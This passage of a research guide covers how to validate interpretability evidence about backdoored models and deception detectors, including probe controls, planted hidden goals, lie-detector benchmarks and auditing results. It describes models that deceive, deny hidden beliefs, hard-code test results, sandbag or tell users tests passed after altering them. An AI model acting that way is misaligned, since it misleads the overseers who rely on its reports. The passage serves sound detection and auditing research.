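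Three results could overturn this verdict. The recognition may be present at layer 16 but at another token, so the researcher should compare every position in C and in the controls with genuine triggers. High similarity at one of C's positions would move C towards A's verdict. The control with plain instructions to answer wrongly could show that the direction represents a general intention to fail. C might then work like a garbled instruction, and A's ablation would no longer show that its wrong answers depend on the audit concept. Finally, if random edits had raised C's accuracy to 75%, the 78% after ablation would be almost no evidence about the audit direction.

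### From patterns of readings to claims

The table gives the strongest claim each pattern supports, assuming the researcher set the thresholds on the controls beforehand. "Restores" means that ablating the concept direction brings back the normal output but a random edit of the same size doesn't.

| Probe | Middle-layer similarity | Ablation | Strongest justified claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Restores | The input engages the concept, the output depends on it, and the route matches genuine triggers from the middle layers |
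| High | Low | Restores | The output depends on a later state that genuine triggers also produce |
| High | High | No effect | The concept is probably present, but there is no evidence that the output depends on it |
| High | Low | No effect | Something in the input raises the probe score |
| Low | High | No effect | The input shares some processing with genuine triggers, but not demonstrably the concept |
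| Low | Low | No effect | The input is probably a bypass |
| Low | Any | Restores | The output is sensitive to the edit |
| Any | Any | A random edit works as well | Disturbing the activation changes the output |
| Any | Any | Fails on genuine triggers too | None about use, because the ablation is not a valid test |

Ablation often has no effect even when a high reading has passed careful controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with sparse-autoencoder latents selected for being much more active before a particular word than elsewhere. This criterion rejected all 16 artificial control latents. But of the latents it accepted, only 45% had a specific effect on predicting the word when ablated, compared with 0.5% of latents that were equally active but not associated with the word. A researcher who relied on the association alone would therefore have overstated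 the role of more than half of the accepted latents.

If the probe and the ablation use the same direction at the same place, ablation should not restore the output when the probe score is low, because there is little to remove. This can happen, however, when the intervention covers other layers or pushes the activation beyond the neutral average. In the model that marks evaluations, one direction had a median AUROC of 0.485 as a probe, slightly worse than guessing. Yet Donnelly and colleagues raised the share of marked answers on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8% by adding that direction at six layers, and lowered it to 0.2% by steering in the opposite direction. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without indicating which inputs normally cause it.

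The last row requires care, because a failed test is easy to report as a negative result. Quirke set conditions that an intervention had to meet before its result counted, such as measurably changing the output. When the intervention met them, 0 successes in 32 trials supported the limited conclusion that the true success rate was probably below 10.9%. An attempt on another model failed before the intervention took place, so Quirke didn't count it as evidence for either side.

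### Why agreeing instruments count for less than their number

Suppose the researcher tries to confirm C's probe score with a sparse-autoencoder latent and a similarity score, both at layer 26, and both are high. All three scores are computed from the same activation, so they are not independent evidence. If the string pushed that activation towards the audit direction by accident, all three scores are affected.

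For two linear readings, the correlation between their errors is easy to estimate. Let δ be the accidental part of the activation, *v* the probe's direction and *w* the latent's reading direction. The errors are then $v\cdot\delta$ and $w\cdot\delta$. If δ is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the errors equals the cosine between *v* and *w*, so a cosine of 0.7 gives a correlation of 0.7. A search does not produce every direction of δ with equal probability, so the real correlation can be higher, and the researcher should measure it on optimised controls.

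Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent instruments:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of instruments and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Three instruments with an average correlation of 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent instruments. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right.

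Ten language models that judge which of two answers is better had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right in 91–93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as 1.4. Using models from different companies did not make the errors independent, and using different types of instrument may not either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found all nine judges wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These results concern judges, but the same arithmetic applies to probes.

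Evidence that doesn't come from the same activation adds more. For C, that could be the string's effect on a copy of the model without the backdoor, or the change in accuracy after ablation. But the ablation and the probe are both misleading if the direction has the wrong label.

### Picking the best of many candidates

A, B and C were selected from a larger set of candidates. A search may return hundreds of texts, and a researcher naturally examines the most striking ones. A candidate can rank first because its effect is strong or because measurement error raised its score, and usually both contribute. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the top candidate's observed score is therefore too high on average and that ordinary confidence intervals for it are invalid.

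*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when the researcher selects on fresh data:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000.

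If 1,000 candidates all reduce accuracy to exactly 45%, $h^2$ is zero. Testing each on 50 questions gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the best candidate will appear to reduce accuracy to about 45 − 3.2 × 7, or roughly 22%, making it look stronger than the genuine trigger. On 500 new questions, accuracy with that candidate would be close to 45%.

If 100 candidates have probe scores that average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half of the variance is measurement error, the highest score will be about 0.83, of which about 0.31 is error. C's score of 0.8 would therefore be much weaker evidence if the researcher had chosen C because of that score. Reporting only candidates that score above a threshold also inflates the reported scores, even without a ranking. If a candidate's true value is one standard error below the threshold, the measurements that pass will be about 1.5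 standard errors too high on average.

A fresh sample removes the bias only if it replaces whatever caused the error. New questions correct an accuracy figure that was high by chance, but if a probe misreads a string, the correction requires a second probe that wasn't used to choose the candidate. Choosing among instruments also requires fresh data because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, picking the best of many autoencoders on the test data can make them look better than they are.

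When no second probe is available, the researcher can repeat the whole selection on controls, taking the best of 100 optimised controls as the comparison for the best of 100 candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar test with randomised networks and computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of control results at least as high as the observed one}}{B+1}$$

where *B* is the number of controls. With 19 control searches, none of whose winners scores as high as C, the result is 1/20, or 0.05. Fewer searches could not give a lower value, however striking C looks.

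### What the report has to state

Missing details can make two sound studies impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Anyone comparing checks on a found input likewise needs the details of how each check was done.

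- The target concept in words, the claim (presence, use or shared route), and the layer from which any shared route begins.
- The full text of the input, the score that the search maximised, the number of runs and candidates, and the rule for choosing among them.
- The source and size of every comparison set, with separate results for each.
- The layer, token position and threshold, and whether the researcher fixed them before reading the candidate.
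- The direction used in each intervention, the value that replaced the reading, and the results for random edits and genuine triggers.
- The number of questions, the uncertainty of each figure, and which data served for selection and which for the final test.
- The candidates and tests that failed, including invalid ones.
- The code and, where possible, the model and the saved activations.

Separate results for each benchmark matter because an average can hide that a probe doesn't work. One of the probes that Donnelly and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark and between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three. The prompts in the first benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone was almost enough to predict whether the model would add the sign.

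Readers need to see the failures to know how many chances there were to find something. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports all 141 hypotheses its researchers tested. About 40 looked positive at first, about 27 survived the main control, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one.

The report should also state the assumptions needed to draw a causal claim from an intervention, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues for the whole field. The verdict on A assumes that ablation removed the audit concept and that it left the rest of the computation normal. The result for prompts that plainly tell the model to answer wrongly is evidence about the first assumption, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions under the same ablation is evidence about the second.

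## Deception and hidden goals when no genuine trigger is known

The verdicts on A, B and C relied on genuine audit logs, which fixed the top of the scale for both instruments and confirmed that the ablation worked. A researcher who searches an ordinary model for inputs that make it deceive people has no such reference, because nobody has a confirmed example of that model intending to deceive. Optimised controls still show how often a detector fires by mistake. But its detection rate is unknown, so a low reading could mean that the model isn't deceiving anyone or that the detector misses this kind of deception.

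### Why a deception detector is hard to validate

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue from four premises that the lack of confirmed examples is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception. By strategic deception they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome.

1. Validating a deception detector requires examples that a researcher can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
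2. Whether an example is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends.
3. The model's output alone doesn't reveal its beliefs and intentions.
4. Working them out is the detector's job.

If all four hold, the researcher needs the detector's results in order to check the detector.

Confirming that a detector trained on simple lies generalises to strategic deception would require labelled examples of strategic deception. The detector may well generalise, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out.

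Beliefs and intentions matter because the same behaviour can have very different causes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just as persistently at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. They suspect that a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is also acting out of habit, since nothing suggests that it wants Alice to believe anything in particular.

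Outputs are a poor guide to beliefs, partly because a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and label a contradictory answer as a lie. This assumes that the model still believes its first answer. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to talk out of that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

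Intentions are also hard to infer. In another example, a user asked Gemma 3 a biology question, claimed that the right answer would help to build a bioweapon, and allowed only a single letter in reply. The model frequently gave a wrong letter, then wrote that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A dataset that kept only the letter would count this as deception, even though the model had told the user what it was doing. Such mistakes may be common. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed.

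The fourth premise is the weakest, because a model's beliefs can also show in its actions, its written reasoning or its answers elsewhere. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) state the circularity more precisely. Demonstrating that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so testers can only use models whose lies they can detect in at least one setting. A researcher can still establish the belief in one setting and test the detector in another, but the result may not apply to lies that leave no evidence in any setting.

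Wrong labels can also make the wrong detector look best. Suppose a test set contains 500 responses labelled as deceptive because they contradict the model's neutral answers, but in 125 of them the model is openly role-playing. A perfect detector of intent would flag only the other 375 and appear to miss a quarter of the deception. A detector that responds to any false statement would flag all 500 and get a perfect score.

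### Four representations behind a "deception" reading

At least four different representations could produce a high reading on a deception detector. For each one, the table gives an input that should activate it while activating the others as little as possible, and a comparison that helps identify it.

| Representation | Input | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deception as a topic | A request for an accurate summary of a fraud trial | Honest answers about fraud against lies about cooking |
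| A statement is false | A pupil's sum, 7 + 6 = 11, for the model to mark | The same sum with the answer 13 |
| Playing a liar | A request for a scene in which a swindler correctly tells a stranger the time | The same line spoken by an honest character |
| Intending to mislead | A sales task in which a true but selective answer would hide a car's accident | The same task with a buyer who already knows about the accident |

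The swindler's line is true, so a false statement can't explain the reading. But the scene is still about deceit, so the researcher needs a news report about a swindler as a further control.

Intention is the hardest to isolate, because a prompt can give the model a motive to mislead but can't guarantee that the model adopts it. Comparing the two buyers isn't enough either. The UK AISI agenda asks whether researchers looking for a model's own beliefs are instead finding latents for what the model takes the user to believe. A latent that changes when the buyer learns of the accident might represent only the buyer's knowledge. It would be better to vary whom the model works for as well:

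- A representation of the accident should be active in all four versions.
- A representation of the buyer's knowledge should follow that knowledge, whoever the model works for.
- An intention to mislead should appear only when the model works for the seller and the buyer doesn't know.

If ablating the representation with this last pattern makes the model mention the accident, the omission depended on that representation. The model might still be treating the sale as fiction. To test for this, the researcher could present the same task once as a story and once through realistic tools and records.

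Training data often mix representations of deceptive intent and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues interpret their probes as detecting deceptive intent, but the baseline instruction is to "pretend" to be a deceptive person, so a probe trained with it could equally be detecting role-play.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They checked the resulting 8,916 answers by hand. A probe could separate the true answers from the false ones just by recognising the persona's prompt, so they also placed both answers after that prompt. In a further test, only the wrong answer followed an instruction about format. For example, the model had to put the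 answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | Wrong answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
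| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, including some where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the format test, the first probe usually rated the right answer as the more deceptive one, apparently because that answer broke the format. Only one of the earlier probes scored above 0.4 on this test, and that probe scored 0 on another test, in which a persona privately held a false belief.

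Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row themselves. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so they find its perfect score on the format test unsurprising. The 0.976 is stronger evidence because the training data contained no personas. But they define a lie as anything that contradicts the default assistant's answers, so the result supports a claim only about falsehood. The probe would presumably fire just as readily on false statements that aren't meant to deceive, such as an actor's lines.

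A probe that passes every control may still be affected by a confounder the controls don't cover. On Gemma 4, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special tests devised by von Klinski and colleagues, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably other confounders they haven't identified.

Their design also works for an input found by search. The researcher places a true and a false answer after the input and records the probe's reading on each. If the input raises both readings equally, the probe is responding to the input's text rather than to the falsehood.

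Even a reliable detector of deceptive intent would miss some harmful behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a deceptive version of Mistral 7B with a version it calls the Fanatic. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the deceptive model in 96% of cases, the Fanatic in 21% and the honest baseline in 33%. The Fanatic's low rate is correct if it really conceals nothing, but that rate is not evidence that the model is safe.

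### Checking the model's knowledge separately

One response to the ground-truth problem is to look for cases where the model says something it believes is untrue. Smith and colleagues consider this workaround promising but incomplete, since it still requires knowing what the model believes. It would also miss the car seller's answer, which is true but selective. Its advantage is that researchers can sometimes check a model's knowledge separately.

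Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*). They wrote 90 questions and collected the relevant facts from an uncensored model. Over ten answers to each question, one Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning to encourage honesty, using data that contained nothing about the censored subjects, it revealed 73%, so it must already have known these facts.

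Casademunt and colleagues then trained linear probes using a pair of instructions, one asking for accurate information and the other for inaccurate information. For one model, these probes detected false answers about censored subjects almost as well as the model did when asked to judge its own responses, but for the other model they did worse. The training data were unrelated to censorship, although the researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by results on ten censored questions. They also left out responses on which their measures of honesty disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the accuracy figures apply only to the clearer cases.

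The study shows that the models had the knowledge, and that something in their activations distinguished many of their false answers from true ones. It doesn't show that the models intended to mislead, because training could have taught them to recite certain statements whenever certain subjects come up.

Labels can also come from the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a first-person account of a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", using the feminine ending. When asked directly, it reasons that it should deny knowing the user's gender and then does so. The translation shows that the model acts on the belief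 in a task that doesn't ask about it. By contrast, when they surveyed seven families of existing model organisms, they found little evidence that most of those models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Detectors did much worse on these organisms than on models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the organisms. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the test included only organisms with readable reasoning.

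Smith and colleagues point out that labels from written reasoning cover only deception that the model puts into words, so a detector could do well by recognising those words. It might then fail on a model that deceives without writing down its plan, and there would be no labels for that model to reveal the failure.

A third reply is to look for agreement between different methods. If a model contradicts its neutral answers, reasons about hiding the truth and activates a well-tested probe, the evidence for deception is stronger than any one of these signs would provide. UK AISI lists combining activation monitoring with interrogation as an open question. However, agreement would not rule out role-play. A model that takes the prompt as an invitation to write fiction could show all three signs, because a convincing liar in a story also contradicts the facts and schemes in private. Evidence from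 actions could settle the question, such as an agent telling its user that a test has passed after altering the test. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such behaviour, though they warn that it often has simpler explanations than strategic deception.

These replies show that validation is possible. They give researchers reasonable labels for known falsehoods in some models, but labels for intention remain much less certain.

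### Knowing about a goal, describing it and acting on it

A hidden goal raises a similar problem. A model may know about a goal because its training documents discussed it, describe a goal as its own because the prompt invites a confession, or act on the goal in ordinary tasks. A search could easily find an input that makes a model announce a secret goal, but the announcement shows only that the model can describe one.

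In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied planted behaviours of this kind. Their work followed an auditing game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictitious model called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues collected confessions, removed the revealing parts and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stricter version of this training also penalised the original confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each and two ways of discouraging confession,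 there were 56 models.

A language model acting as investigator then questioned each target model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In some runs, the investigator also received sparse-autoencoder features, which Sheshadri and colleagues collected while the target responded to 50 general prompts. They kept the 50 strongest features at each token and discarded positions where those features had no common theme.

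The features clearly helped with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. In models that had learned it from documents and had the milder training against confession, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the features and 8 of 16 with them. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about policy, and it discovered that the model was biased specifically against AI regulation. This is a selected example, however, and the features provided little benefit overall on any type of model. Two methods that only sampled the model's text succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same target.

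For another behaviour, the active features were relevant but didn't help. The model's hidden flaw was writing programs that hard-coded the expected test results instead of solving the problem. Latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions were active, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The latents indicated the subject, but the investigator still had to guess what the model did with it.

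Those latents could also be active in a model that learned about PRISM-4's views on regulation from training documents but doesn't share them. To test whether the model acts on the goal, the researcher can ask it to comment on two similar bills, one about AI and one about food safety, without mentioning the goal. If only the AI bill attracts unusual criticism, the behaviour is present. If ablating the latents removes the extra criticism and leaves the rest of the answer intact, the behaviour depends on them. Sheshadri and colleagues used the latents as leads for further questions and did not run this causal test.

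Sheshadri and colleagues could score every audit because they knew the answer. Without extra tools, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. In the rest, all ten of its guesses were wrong, but in a real audit those lists might have looked just as plausible as the correct ones. Knowing the answer also let the researchers identify false confessions. When they steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to flaws they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. However, the original Llama model has unplanned quirks of its own, so some guesses scored as wrong may have described real behaviour.

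### From trained-in flaws to unplanned ones

Success rates vary too much between model organisms for any single figure to be a safe estimate for an unplanned flaw. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. Internal tools raised success on the easiest group but, on average, slightly lowered it on models with the stricter training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that develop gradually during ordinary training.

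A lie detector may score poorly because of the model organism it is tested on. If the organism has learned to give a false answer automatically and holds no contrary belief, the detector is right not to flag the answer, but the benchmark counts this as a miss.

Some good results have turned out to depend on details of the test. Cooney and colleagues repeated an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which they cite as originally catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that classify a model's text. These caught 89% of sandbagging when the data came from different models, but only 2% when the honest and dishonest answers came from the same model,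 because the detectors had learned to identify which model wrote the text. A probe trained to distinguish a model organism from its untrained original could have the same problem, so the honest and dishonest examples should come from a single model.

Training a detector on realistic lies doesn't ensure that it reliably recognises other kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples of models' own answers in 12 settings and fine-tuned models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Detectors transferred best between similar settings, such as two in which the model claimed to be unable to do something. These detectors answered a question instead of reading activations, so the figures don't apply to probes, but a probe can learn the same superficial patterns.

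Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the supposed lies involved no concealment. In one setting, a star beside a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the process that wrote the explanation had no access to the star's effect, the explanation was false, but there was no intention to conceal for a detector to find.

The censorship in these models is closer to an unplanned flaw because nobody built the models to test detectors, though their developers presumably trained the censorship on purpose. Probes for factual accuracy carried over to the censored models fairly well. Sparse autoencoders did not help reveal what the models were hiding, because most of the latents that Casademunt and colleagues examined were closely tied to the words that activated them.

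A deception detector can generalise only if different cases of deception share some internal mechanism. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive kinds to have separate mechanisms. Strategic deception might have a common one, but this is an open question. Internal detectors can also be optimised against, a risk that *Avoiding AI Deception* illustrates.

Researchers can at least measure how much a check depends on the way a flaw was planted. They can plant the same flaw by several methods, choose the check's layer, direction and threshold using models from some of those methods, and test it on models from the others. If the check performs much worse on the test models, that is a strong warning against applying it to unplanned flaws. A small drop in performance is encouraging, but an unplanned flaw could still differ more from all of the planted versions than those versions differ from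 each other.
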